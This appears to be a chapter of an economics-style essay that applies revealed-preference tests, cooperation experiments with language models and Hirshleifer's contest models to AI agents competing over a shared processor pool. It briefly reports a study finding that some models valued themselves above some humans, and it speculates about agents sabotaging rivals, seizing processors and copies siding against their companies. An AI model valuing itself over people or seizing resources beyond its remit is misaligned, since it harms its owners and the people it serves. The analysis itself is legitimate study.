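Some revealed-preference tests use budgets instead of pairs. Suppose an agent has 10 credits a night to spend on fast and slow processor hours. On Monday a fast hour costs 1 credit and a slow hour costs 2, and the agent buys 2 fast and 4 slow. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and it buys 4 fast and 2 slow. Tuesday's bundle would have cost only 8 credits on Monday, so on Monday the agent seemed to prefer the bundle it bought. Monday's bundle would also have cost only 8 credits on Tuesday, so on Tuesday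 the agent seemed to have the opposite preference. No utility function that always values extra hours can explain both purchases. Economists measure the inconsistency by how far they must shrink the budgets before the contradiction disappears. In this case they must shrink the budgets to 80%, so the agent scores 0.8.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases without such contradictions always fit some utility function. Andrews argues that this makes the test useful for AI, because nobody has to know the right answers in advance. In an early example from 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to spend. Its average score was above 0.997, higher than people's scores in similar experiments. Andrews notes that the experiment used only two goods and few budgets, so the model had few chances to contradict itself.

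Harder tests have produced more failures. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) tested models on all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and found widespread violations, though far fewer when the models reasoned for longer. Wen (2025) found that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert, the kind of role companies routinely give their agents, made its purchases substantially less consistent.

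In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between outcomes from a wide range of scenarios, not only financial ones, and checked whether a single utility function could account for the answers. The fit was better for larger and more capable models. The researchers also found that some models valued themselves above some humans. The trend towards consistency matches Omohundro's prediction, but his explanation does not apply because these models had not rewritten themselves.

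Critics objected that a forced choice makes a model state a preference even when it has none. This is not a serious problem if the researchers vary the order of the options, because an indifferent model's answers then split evenly. A better objection is that the answers record what a model says when questioned in its usual role as an assistant, and it may act differently when it has tools and a task. Mazeika has also said that when models reason first, the rates at which they trade some people's lives against others' move much closer to one to one. If so, some of the strangest values come from answering without reasoning first.

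### Generosity in one-off games

An agent can be both consistent and generous, so selfishness has to be tested separately. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Each game was a separate conversation, so the model could not build a reputation or face retaliation in a later game. In the version with the strongest temptation to defect, players earned 45 points each if both cooperated and 15 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 90 and the other player 10.

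A selfish second player always defects. After the first player cooperated, 15% of people in this version also cooperated, while GPT-4o did so 90% of the time. Across six versions with different payoffs, the averages were 31% for people and 98% for GPT-4o.

A fixed weight *w* on the other player's payoff can't describe this behavior. The second player chooses between 45 points each and a 90–10 split in its own favor. Giving up 45 points so that the other player gains 35 is worthwhile only if *w* is above about 1.3, which means caring more about the other player than about oneself. An agent with that weight would also cooperate with a defector, but GPT-4o did so only 2% of the time.

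Lu and colleagues found that a dislike of being ahead fit GPT-4o's choices better. GPT-4o behaved as if it lost 0.61 points for each point it was ahead of the other player, and almost nothing for each point it was behind. Defecting on a cooperator is then worth 90 − 0.61 × 80, or about 41, which is less than the 45 for cooperating. For people, the estimated loss was 0.24 points, which makes defecting worth about 71. However, GPT-4o may have been following a rule such as "cooperate when possible", because its choices barely changed with the payoffs, while people cooperated more when they gave up fewer points by doing so.

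OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and they behaved very differently in the same games. Their cooperation was close to zero, except that they accepted unequal offers when the alternative was to get almost nothing. Although nobody had told them to be selfish, they are the closest match to *homo economicus* in any of these experiments.

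### Does reasoning make models selfish?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models in a public goods game. Seven agents running the same model each received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. If all seven share one pot, a contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.23 to the agent that gave it. The group therefore earns the most when every agent contributes all its tokens, but each agent earns more by keeping its own.

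The game ran for 15 rounds. In each round, agents could join either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without that option. The instructions gave the rules but no goal. The table shows the average contribution and how often agents contributed 5 tokens or fewer, which the experimenters counted as free riding.

| Model | Type | Average contribution | Free riding |
|---|---|---|---|
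| Llama-3.3-70B | Non-reasoning | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Non-reasoning | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Non-reasoning | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Non-reasoning | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |

Every non-reasoning model contributed more than every reasoning model. People in the 2006 experiment that inspired the design contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as much as the model that contributed the most. The o1-mini agents free rode the most and earned about 40 tokens each per round, roughly what they would have had if nobody contributed, while the GPT-4o agents earned 48.

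It is less clear that reasoning itself is the cause. Within o3-mini, more reasoning effort went with higher average contributions, although free riding was also most common at high effort. The high-effort setting and o1-preview had only one run each. The reasoning models also differ from the others in their training, not just in how long they reason.

The agents' explanations suggest that some of the cooperation was a mistake. An o1-mini agent wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", which is correct for a single round. A Llama agent also wanted more for itself, but it contributed all 20 tokens to maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". It also hoped to attract rewards, but without them a contributor gets back less from the project than it puts in. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but if this pattern is common, cooperation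 that rests on the error will disappear as models improve.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested more directly whether reasoning causes models to cooperate less. They prompted a single model, GPT-4o, to reason step by step or to reflect on its answer in a public goods game. They then compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from several developers in six games of cooperation and punishment, and found that the reasoning models consistently cooperated less.

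Whether less cooperation counts as a failure depends on the standard used to score it. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treated defection as the rational choice in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and high joint earnings as a sign of "collective rationality" in an endlessly repeated one. The models tested, many of them already old, leaned towards cooperation. The reasoning models in these experiments are also now old, and the direction of the difference in cooperation is more likely to hold for current models than its size.

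### Training a model to be selfish

Developers and owners do not have to accept a model's default. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, to produce one selfish agent and one moral agent. The selfish agent's utility is its own expected payoff, given what it believes the other player will do. The moral agent's utility is

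(1 − κ) × (its expected payoff against the opponent it expects) + κ × (its payoff if the opponent used the same strategy as itself).

The second part stands for Kant's principle that one should act as one could want everyone to act. Lu and colleagues set κ to 0.5, which weights the two parts equally.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, suppose the moral agent's opponent is certain to defect. The agent values cooperating at half of 0 plus half of 3, or 1.5, and defecting at 1, so it cooperates. If the opponent is certain to cooperate, both choices are worth 3. The formula leaves out the other player's payoff, so this agent cooperates without caring about anyone else, which neither the selfish model nor an altruistic *w* allows for.

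Each agent learned from 400 examples of the two-step prisoner's dilemma. Every example had different payoffs and a worked calculation of the best choice under the agent's utility function. After training, the selfish agent never cooperated as second player when the first player had cooperated, whereas the original GPT-4o did so 98% of the time. The moral agent cooperated with 89% of cooperators and 6% of defectors.

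The moral agent's one large lapse in cooperation suggests that it had learned more than a habit of being nice. In the version with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, it returned only 32% of favours. A player is equally likely to move first or second, so if everyone cooperates when moving first and defects when moving second, each averages 50 points, more than the 45 from mutual cooperation. Defecting against a first mover who cooperates is therefore part of the rule that would earn players the most points if everyone followed it.

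The selfish agent was less coherent. It always cooperated when it moved first, even in the version where defecting was most tempting. There, by its own stated beliefs, cooperating was worth about 28 points and defecting about 50. In a trust game, where one player invests and the other can keep everything, it gave money back 55% of the time. It also turned down 15 points when refusing left it with 10. Lu and colleagues suspect that their examples included too many cases where cooperating first was the right answer.

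Risk attitudes were easier to install. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0045 and, separately, towards 0.0001. On portfolios outside the training data, they measured 0.00456 and 0.000087. They also trained the model to ignore the position of the options, which almost eliminated its position bias. But they tested the model only on the kind of choice it was trained on, while Lu and colleagues trained on one game and tested on others.

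### Instructions, training and owners

GPT-4o still cooperated at high rates when Lu and colleagues merely told it that it was purely self-interested. Instructions had more effect in a price-setting game, where it set noticeably higher prices under a prompt that stressed long-run profit than under one that stressed undercutting the rival. This may be because the pricing prompts described a way to play, while the self-interest prompt described a character. Newer models may well follow either kind of prompt more closely.

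Training made the largest difference. With the same instructions, GPT-4o returned nearly every favour, while o3-mini returned almost none. Training also seems to give models a goal when their instructions don't, since nobody had asked the o1-mini agents in the public goods game to maximise anything.

The points in these experiments belonged to no one, whereas the processor hours at the pool belong to the company. An agent that gives hours to a rival because it dislikes being ahead is giving away the company's property, and the company has an obvious reason to choose a different model or fine-tune this one. Play that counts as selfish in these games would be loyalty to the owner in a company's agent. Market pressure could therefore push agents towards *homo economicus* even if developers release generous models, and the 400 examples that Lu and colleagues used suggest that the change would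 take little training.

The experiments provide less evidence about which of the four selves in the earlier table an agent serves. All seven players in each public goods game ran the same model, and the o1-mini agents still exploited one another, so copies of a model do not automatically act as a team. But the players saw each other only as anonymous participants. An experimenter testing whether copies would side with each other against their companies would have to tell them who they were playing and let them help a copy in a way that harmed their own company.

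## Fighting and producing when no one rules

An agent at the pool has a limited number of processor hours, and it finishes no work in the hours it uses to cancel a rival's jobs or guard its own. The prisoner's dilemma includes this lost work in fixed payoffs and allows only two moves. Hirshleifer's model of anarchy lets each side choose how hard to fight, so it predicts how much of the pool the agents will waste and when the arrangement will collapse.

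### Hirshleifer's model

In the 1995 paper, Hirshleifer has each contestant divide the resources it holds between production and fighting, which includes defence as well as attack. Suppose the pool supplies 100 hours a night and an agent's income is the number of hours it spends on its own jobs. Let *F*₁ and *F*₂ be the hours the two agents spend on fighting, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ the shares of the pool they end up holding. Then

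*p*₁/*p*₂ = (*F*₁/*F*₂)^*m*

Economists call such a formula a contest success function. The exponent *m*, the decisiveness of fighting, measures how strongly an advantage in effort turns into an advantage in resources. An agent that fights twice as hard as its rival holds about 1.4 times as much if *m* is 0.5, twice as much if *m* is 1, and four times as much if *m* is 2. In *Anarchy*, Skaperdas (2005) treats *m* as a property of military technology. The large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years War would have a higher *m* than the feudal levies of medieval Europe.

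The agents pay for fighting out of what they hold. If the first agent spends a fraction *f*₁ of its holdings on fighting, then *F*₁ is 100 × *p*₁ × *f*₁, and likewise for the second. The shares now appear on both sides of the formula, and solving for them gives

*p*₁/*p*₂ = (*f*₁/*f*₂)^(*m*/(1 − *m*))

The new exponent is larger than *m* because an agent with a bigger share has more resources to fight with, which wins it a still bigger share. When *m* is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so an agent whose fighting fraction is 10% above its rival's holds 10% more than the rival. When *m* is 0.9, the exponent is 9, and the same agent holds about 2.4 times as much as the rival.

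To find the Nash equilibrium, suppose both agents fight equally hard and the first considers raising *f* by 1%. The ratio of shares would rise by *m*/(1 − *m*) per cent, and the first agent's own share by half of that, since it starts with half the pool. But the fraction it has left for jobs would shrink by *f*/(1 − *f*) per cent. Neither agent gains from a change when the two effects cancel:

*m*/(2(1 − *m*)) = *f*/(1 − *f*), so *f* = *m*/(2 − *m*)

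| Decisiveness *m* | Fraction spent on fighting | Income of each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 47.4 |
| 0.25 | 14% | 42.9 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33.3 |
| 0.75 | 60% | 20.0 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 9.1 |

Both agents would be better off if they fought less. With *m* at 0.5, they would earn 45 hours each if both cut their fighting to 10% of their holdings. But if only one did, the other could earn about 54 by fighting with 23%, which would leave the first with 27. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, except that each agent chooses how much to fight rather than picking one of two moves.

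The anarchy lasts in equilibrium, but it is not peace in the ordinary sense. In a 1991 essay quoted in Caruso's *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, Hirshleifer explained that the parties choose a steady level of effort somewhere between struggle and accommodation, rather than choosing between war and peace. If a third of the pool's hours go to attack and defence, that could mean nightly raids or strong defences that nobody tests.

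### How the balance fails

According to Hirshleifer, anarchy lasts only if fighting is not too decisive and incomes stay above the viability minimum, the income below which a contestant cannot survive. If each agent at the pool needs 10 hours a night, the balance at *m* = 0.9 fails because an income of 9.1 hours is too low. Two agents can both survive only if *m* is below about 0.89.

When *m* reaches 1, the balance fails even if the agents need no income. Suppose the contest runs in rounds, and each agent fights with the same fixed fraction of what it won in the round before. A lead of 2 to 1 then becomes 2^*m* to 1 after one round. If *m* is 0.5, the lead shrinks to 1.4, then 1.2, then 1.1, so the agents drift back to equality. If *m* is 1.5, it grows to 2.8, then 4.8, then 10.4.

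When *m* is exactly 1, a lead neither shrinks nor grows by itself, but even a slight advantage in effort accumulates. An agent that spends 34% of its holdings on fighting against a rival's 33% leads by about 20 to 1 after 100 rounds. With *m* at 0.5, the same difference in effort would never give it a lead of more than 3%. An agent can answer a rival's small increase only by matching it, and since the rival has the same reason to go higher, there is no level at which both would stop.

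Adding contestants doesn't make the first condition easier to meet, and it makes the second much harder. For *N* equal agents, the fighting fraction is *m*(*N* − 1)/(*N* − *m*), which reduces to the earlier formula when *N* is 2. Each agent's income is 100(1 − *m*)/(*N* − *m*) hours. With *m* at 0.5, three agents earn 20 hours each, five earn 11.1 and six earn 9.1. If the minimum is 10, the pool supports only five agents, because a sixth would push everyone below the minimum until one dropped out.

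Here the newcomers bring no resources, so each one only divides the same 100 hours further. Caruso points out that the effect of adding contestants depends on this assumption. In models where each contestant has its own resources and adds to a common output, new entrants increase the total to be shared.

Anarchy can end in hierarchy or in amorphy. High decisiveness favours hierarchy, because one agent's lead grows until that agent can dictate terms to the others. A hierarchy may also grow out of a market for protection, in which weaker agents pay a stronger one to defend them. Amorphy occurs when resources are too fleeting to defend. Hirshleifer notes that biologists call the resulting rivalry scramble competition, in which each animal consumes what it can on the move. At the pool, the agents would stop attacking each other's slots and race to submit jobs first. This race can also be wasteful,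 but a strong defence gives an agent no advantage in it.

Hirshleifer's model treats every contestant as a single actor, which is doubtful if a contestant is a company's fifty copies. A copy that looks after its own process bears all the losses from its fighting but shares the gains with the other forty-nine, so it has a reason to leave the fighting to them. Hausken (2006), in *The stability of anarchy and breakdown of production*, added this problem to the model and found the opposite result, that a balance survives even when *m* is above 1 and the income requirements are strict. The balance becomes easier to upset as *m* rises but does not collapse abruptly. If Hausken is right, disloyalty inside the teams helps keep the peace between them, and a developer who trained the copies to act as one would remove that protection.

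### When only the output is at stake

The collapse at *m* = 1 also depends on what the winner can take. In Skaperdas's version of the model, which economists know as guns versus butter, each side's resources are safe and only its output can be captured. If each agent has 50 hours and they fight over finished results that either could sell, the loser keeps its 50 hours and can fight just as hard the next night. When an hour of work produces one result, each agent spends a fraction *m*/(1 + *m*) of its hours on fighting. This is a third when *m* is 0.5, as before, but only half when *m* is 1 and two thirds when *m* is 2. More decisive fighting always wastes more, yet the agents still get 16.7 results each when *m* is 2, where Hirshleifer's agents could not coexist.

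In this version, a poorer agent can catch up with a richer one, which Hirshleifer named the paradox of power. Caruso shows that when *m* is 1, each side puts a quarter of their combined resources into fighting, as long as neither has more than three times as much as the other. If one agent has 60 hours and the other has 40, each spends 25 hours fighting. They produce 50 results in the remaining hours and get 25 each. The poorer agent catches up because its own work would add little to the total, while fighting gets it a share of what the richer agent produces.

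Beyond a ratio of 3 to 1, the poorer side puts everything into fighting, and the gap narrows without closing. One doubt about Hobbes's claim of equality is that one agent might have a thousand times the computing power of another. By the same formula, an agent with 1 hour facing an agent with 1,000 would end up with about 31 results, and the larger agent with 939. The larger agent could leave it with almost nothing by fighting harder, but at some point it would gain more by spending the extra hours on work. With *m* at 2, the small agent would get only about 6 results, which is still more than it could produce alone. Decisive weapons therefore remove much of the protection that comes from being too small to bother with.

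Differences in productivity also work against the better producer. Skaperdas shows that the less productive side fights more because it gives up less output for each hour of fighting. Suppose *m* is 1, both agents have 50 hours, and one installs a scheduler that lets it finish four results an hour instead of one. The upgraded agent now spends about 21 hours fighting, while its rival spends about 42 and takes two thirds of everything produced. The upgrade raises the upgraded agent's income from 25 results to 42, and the rival's from 25 to 83. Skaperdas compares this to the steppe peoples who repeatedly conquered or took tribute from richer settled states, but warns that the pattern has exceptions. He also reports that Gonzalez (2003) found conditions under which a side would turn down a better technology even if it were free.

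### Contests in which peace can hold

At least one side is armed in each of these equilibria because the shares depend on the ratio of the two sides' fighting efforts. An agent that spends no time fighting loses everything to a rival that spends a minute. If both were disarmed, either could raise its share from 50% to 100% with almost no effort.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, regarded this as a serious flaw, since two-sided peace and one-sided surrender do sometimes occur. The paper proposed a formula in which success depends on the difference between the efforts:

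*p*₁ = 1/(1 + exp(*k*(*F*₂ − *F*₁)))

Here *k* plays the same role as *m*. When *k* is 0.04, an agent that spends no time fighting still keeps 12% of the prize against a rival that spends 50 hours.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 hours and both agents would have to draw their fighting effort from other resources. If neither fights, each gets 50 hours. An agent's first hour of fighting would raise its share by *k*/4, here one percentage point, and so gain it one hour, the same as it spent. Each further hour would gain less, so disarmament is an equilibrium. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart 2021) gives the general condition, which for this formula is that neither side values the prize at more than 4/*k*. A weapon that doubled *k* would lower that limit from 100 hours to 50, and disarmament would no longer be an equilibrium for a 100-hour prize.

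If one side values the prize much more than the other, the result can be submission. In Hirshleifer's example, the first side values the prize at 400 and the second at 100, with *k* still at 0.04. The first spends about 66 and takes 93% of the prize, while the second does not fight and keeps 7%. Ewerhart proved that the contest always has exactly one equilibrium, and identified two further kinds of equilibrium. In an insurgency, the stronger side keeps a constant guard, and the weaker side usually submits but occasionally attacks without warning, using a force larger than the guard. In a war, both sides vary their efforts at random.

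Hirshleifer thought that the ratio formula fits a uniform battlefield where both sides have full information and their weapons stay effective. He thought the difference formula fits fights where the losers have refuges, information is poor, or the victor gets tired and distracted. But the difference formula gives a lead of ten hours the same weight at 1,010 against 1,000 as at 10 against zero, which is hard to believe of most fights. The exact limit of 4/*k* is therefore less certain than the general conclusion that peace requires some assurance that an undefended party will not lose everything at once.

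Peace of this kind can be unfair. Caruso describes a 1992 model by Skaperdas in which both sides disarm if weapons are ineffective enough and both would give up similar amounts of output by arming. If one side would give up much less, it may arm alone and take the larger share while the other keeps producing. In that equilibrium, one side dominates the other without a fight.

### Settling without disarming

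Even when disarmament is impossible, armed agents can often avoid fighting. In Skaperdas's model, two sides first choose their weapons, then negotiate, and fight only if the negotiation fails. Suppose two equally armed agents have 66 results between them and a fight would destroy a third of these. An even chance of winning the remaining 44 is worth 22 to each, while splitting the results equally without a fight gives each 33. Any division that gives each agent more than 22 is better for both than fighting.

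Skaperdas adds that most people dislike risk, and would prefer half for certain to fighting for the whole, even if fighting destroyed nothing. A winner may also end up with the wrong mix of goods. A country that conquers land and drives out the people living there has more land than it can farm. An agent that seized every processor but not its rival's customer files might have the same problem.

This settlement is a modus vivendi. Its terms depend on how well armed each agent is, and the threat of force upholds them, so neither agent can safely stop arming. Settling avoids the destruction of a fight, but the agents still use up resources preparing for one. Settlement can also fail if the sides misjudge each other's strength, or if power is about to shift.

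### People in a laboratory anarchy

Economists have studied some of these situations in experiments with volunteers. Powell and Wilson published a study of "Hobbesian jungles" in the laboratory in 2008. Smith, Skarbek and Wilson later tested, in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, the philosopher Robert Nozick's argument that people without a state would form associations to protect themselves. Each participant received a commodity and could use it to earn money, to plunder others, or to guard against plunder. Participants could also form groups and pool what they had in the main version of the experiment, but not in the comparison version.

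The option of forming groups did not produce more cooperation, and it may have made conflict worse. Hirshleifer's formula gives some reason to expect less conflict, since merging six contestants into two, with *m* at 0.5, would cut the fraction they spend on fighting from 45% to 33%. But the formula assumes that a merged group behaves as one contestant and that merging leaves *m* unchanged. A group of people may be bolder than its members would be alone, or may find it easier to plunder outsiders than to trust them. The experiment is a reason not to assume that coalitions of agents would calm an anarchy just by reducing the number of rivals.

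### The same quantities in software

Hirshleifer's examples were animals and people, so applying the models to software is an inference. The values of *m*, *k* and the viability minimum for a real pool of processors are guesses.

The theft of computing power is the clearest reason for concern, because a captured processor can run an attack program within minutes, while turning a captured field into an army takes much longer. Agents can then use what they win in the next attack, as in Hirshleifer's model, and the balance fails once *m* reaches 1. If the agents could launch attacks only from machines that their companies owned and guarded elsewhere, Skaperdas's version would fit better, and they could coexist at a higher *m*. Separating the contested processors from the means of attack might therefore improve stability more than weakening the attacks would.

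Speed makes an unstable balance more dangerous. With *m* at 1.5, a split of 51 to 49 becomes more than 99 to 1 in twelve rounds. If a round is a military campaign, twelve rounds take years, and the losing side has time to find allies or change its weapons. If a round takes a minute, the contest would be over before the companies learned about it. Below *m* = 1, faster rounds only bring the agents back to equality sooner.

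Copying could raise or lower decisiveness, *m*. Once an agent has written a program that exploits a flaw, it can attack a hundred targets with little more effort than attacking one. If both agents are looking for the same flaw, the first to find it may take everything, so a small advantage in effort matters a great deal. But defenders can copy a repair just as easily. Where systems have many unrelated flaws, each side will find some of them, and further searching has diminishing returns. Decisiveness is probably higher when all the targets run the same software.

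Copying also makes it easy for a company to add an agent whenever it expects the agent to earn more than it costs. Others can do the same until incomes fall to the viability minimum. With *m* at 0.5 and a minimum of 1 hour a night, the pool would fill up with 50 agents, each spending about half its hours on fighting and earning barely more than 1 hour.

The minimum is less obvious for software than for an elephant seal. An agent stored as a file needs some disk space and can sit idle for years. A running agent has to earn enough for its company to keep paying for it, so the company sets the minimum. An impatient company makes anarchy harder to sustain by shutting its agent down after a few poor nights. A company that subsidises a losing agent keeps the contest going while its money lasts.

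Encryption resembles the refuges in Hirshleifer's argument for the difference formula. An agent can encrypt its files without matching a rival's effort, and even a rival with far more computing power cannot read them. This should make peace easier where the agents mainly want each other's data. Encryption protects processors much less, because a thief can erase an encrypted machine and reuse it. Software also lacks one of the frictions on Hirshleifer's list, since a winning program does not get tired, though it may still run short of processors or of its company's attention.

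Halving the time an attack takes for both agents has different effects under the two formulas. When only the ratio of efforts matters, each agent makes twice as many attacks and still fights for the same fraction of its hours. Under the difference formula, the change halves the largest pool that two unarmed agents would share in peace. With *k* at 0.04, that limit falls from 100 hours to 50, and the agents start to arm over anything larger.

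## Repeated dealings, reputation and collusion

In Hirshleifer's model, tonight's contest affects tomorrow's only through the resources each agent has left. But agents that share a pool every night can also base their behaviour tomorrow on what their rivals do tonight, which gives even a selfish agent a reason for restraint.

In *Introduction to 'The Possibility of Cooperation'*, the political theorist Michael Taylor (1987) used this point against Hobbes. Taylor thought the most persuasive case for the state was that people would not otherwise provide themselves with peace and other shared goods. But he objected that Hobbes in effect treats the prisoner's dilemma as a game people play only once. Even if people face a prisoner's dilemma every time they meet and care only about their own payoffs, Taylor argued, they can rationally cooperate if they keep meeting and know what the others did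 before. He added that a state may change people's preferences and so help create the problem that is supposed to justify it.

### How patient the agents must be

Suppose both agents cooperate until the other defects, and then defect every night for good. Game theorists call this rule grim trigger. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for defecting against a cooperator) and a discount factor of δ, an agent that always cooperates gets

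3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

An agent that defects tonight gets 5 once and 1 on every later night:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which gives

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

An agent that defects gains 2 tonight and loses 2 every night after, so the threat of permanent defection deters it only if it gives tomorrow at least half the weight of today. The threat is believable because once one agent defects for good, the other can do no better than defect too.

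The discount factor δ also has to account for the chance that the dealings end. If the agents value every night equally but the pool has a 10% chance of closing after each one, they should act as if δ were 0.9.

Milder retaliation requires more patience. If the agents defect for only two nights and then forgive, δ must be at least 0.62, and for three nights it must be at least 0.54. A single night is never enough to deter an agent that discounts at all. Tit for tat, in which an agent starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, requires a δ of at least two thirds. It became famous when it won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, although the winner of such a tournament depends on which strategies enter.

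### The folk theorem

According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can use the threat of retaliation to sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on them. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, proved a version for any combination of moves that all players prefer to some Nash equilibrium of the game played once. They also warned that bad equilibria remain. If everyone expects everyone else to defect whatever happens, nobody gains by cooperating alone, however patient they are.

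Other equilibria are peaceful but unfair. Suppose the first agent floods the queue every second night while the second always stays within its half. The first then averages 4 and the second 1.5. The second still prefers this to permanent defection, which would give it only 1. So if both agents threaten grim trigger and δ is above about 0.84, neither gains by departing from the pattern. Taylor's argument shows that peace without a ruler is possible, but it doesn't show that agents will reach a peaceful equilibrium or share its benefits equally.

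### Large groups

Taylor noted that Hume, unlike Hobbes, saw that group size matters, and so partly anticipated the economist Mancur Olson's argument that large groups have trouble acting together. In the public goods game described earlier, size alone raises the patience needed for cooperation only moderately. If each agent contributes its 20 tokens only as long as everyone else does, and the pot still grows by a factor of 1.6, the lowest δ that sustains cooperation is 0.25 for two agents, 0.56 for seven and just under 0.63 for a million.

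Mistakes are the greater difficulty. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance per round of appearing to defect when it meant to cooperate. If two agents play grim trigger, cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average. With 50 agents, at least one appears to defect in about 40% of rounds, so cooperation lasts two or three rounds on average. A large group could ignore occasional defections, but then each agent could sometimes defect without being punished.

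### Whether language models look ahead

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested how the chance of meeting again affects the way language models behave. They ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Most tournaments began with 24 players, made up of two copies each of two language models and ten hand-written strategies such as grim trigger and tit for tat. Each tournament had five phases. In each phase everyone played everyone else, and the strategies that scored best got more copies in the next. Before each move, the models were told how likely the match was to end after that round. The table shows how often the two newer models cooperated.

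| Chance that the match ends | Equivalent δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Only the last row is below the threshold of 0.5. In that condition Gemini almost stopped cooperating, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than in any other. GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase of that tournament, and Gemini held 16 of the 24 places by the end. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, and both models are old, but the difference between them is too large to be due to chance. Gemini's cooperation depended on the prospect of further rounds, as the theory requires, while GPT-4o mini seemed to cooperate more out of habit.

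Tewolde and colleagues used newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximise its own points. Across four games, the models achieved 7% of the possible gain from full cooperation when they played once, and 59% when they kept the same partner and had an 80% chance of another round. In the prisoner's dilemma, results hardly changed when the researchers varied this chance between 70% and 90%. The threshold for those payoffs is also 0.5, so grim trigger can sustain cooperation at every value tested, and the similar results don't show that the models ignored the future.

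In a further simulation, users gradually switched to whichever models scored best. In one-off games this drove out the more cooperative models, as one would expect if designers copy the agents that get the most. In repeated games it raised the gain from cooperation to 99% of the maximum. Competitive pressure can therefore favour cooperation if the same partners keep playing each other.

### Known end dates

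Suppose both agents know that the pool will close after ten nights. On the tenth night they have no future dealings to protect, so both defect. Both can foresee this, so cooperating on the ninth night won't change what happens on the tenth, and they defect on the ninth night too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier night, so they defect every night from the first.

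In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, many of them lasting ten rounds with an announced end. In the cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still cooperated in about 57% of final rounds, whereas people usually do so in 10% to 20%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine but never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all. Affonso ran each pairing of a frontier model and a fixed opponent only once per game, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

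Only GPT-5 Nano came close to what backward induction predicts. Gemini's behaviour resembles a known exception. If there is some chance that the other player is a committed reciprocator, a selfish player may profit by acting like one until near the end. When players don't know when the game will end, backward induction has no known last round to start from. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that models in this position, when able to exchange messages, kept cooperating 89% to 95% of the time through round 15.

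Software often has a known end date, because contracts expire and developers announce when they will retire a model. A rival that sees the date knows when the model will no longer be able to carry out its threats. The date matters less if the company switches to a successor model and the rival holds the company responsible for what the old one did.

### Mistakes and memory

A network fault can slow the queue exactly as flooding would. If two agents play tit for tat and one misreads the other's move, it retaliates, the other retaliates in turn, and they alternate exploiting each other. Both then average 2.5 instead of 3 until another mistake either restores cooperation or locks them into mutual defection. One remedy is to forgive some defections at random. A version of tit for tat in the tournaments of Payne and Alloui-Cros did so 10% of the time. Forgiveness also reduces the punishment for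 deliberate defection, so an agent should forgive only about as often as it expects mistakes.

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play one another and simple human-like strategies over a fixed number of rounds. The models did well in games that reward self-interest, like the prisoner's dilemma, and worse in games that required coordination. They also often did not return to cooperating after the other player defected.

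Some newer models are not much more forgiving. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after it had defected. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 84% and 0.3%. At those rates, Claude would take an average of 22 rounds to cooperate again with a rival that kept defecting, and Gemini more than 300. If a single network fault looked like a defection, two such agents could go on defecting against each other for many rounds.

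Machines may be able to keep better records than people. Two companies could have every request to the pool signed and logged, so that an agent could check whether a slow night was an attack. But the log does not help an agent that starts afresh each evening without reading it, and even reading all of it may not help.

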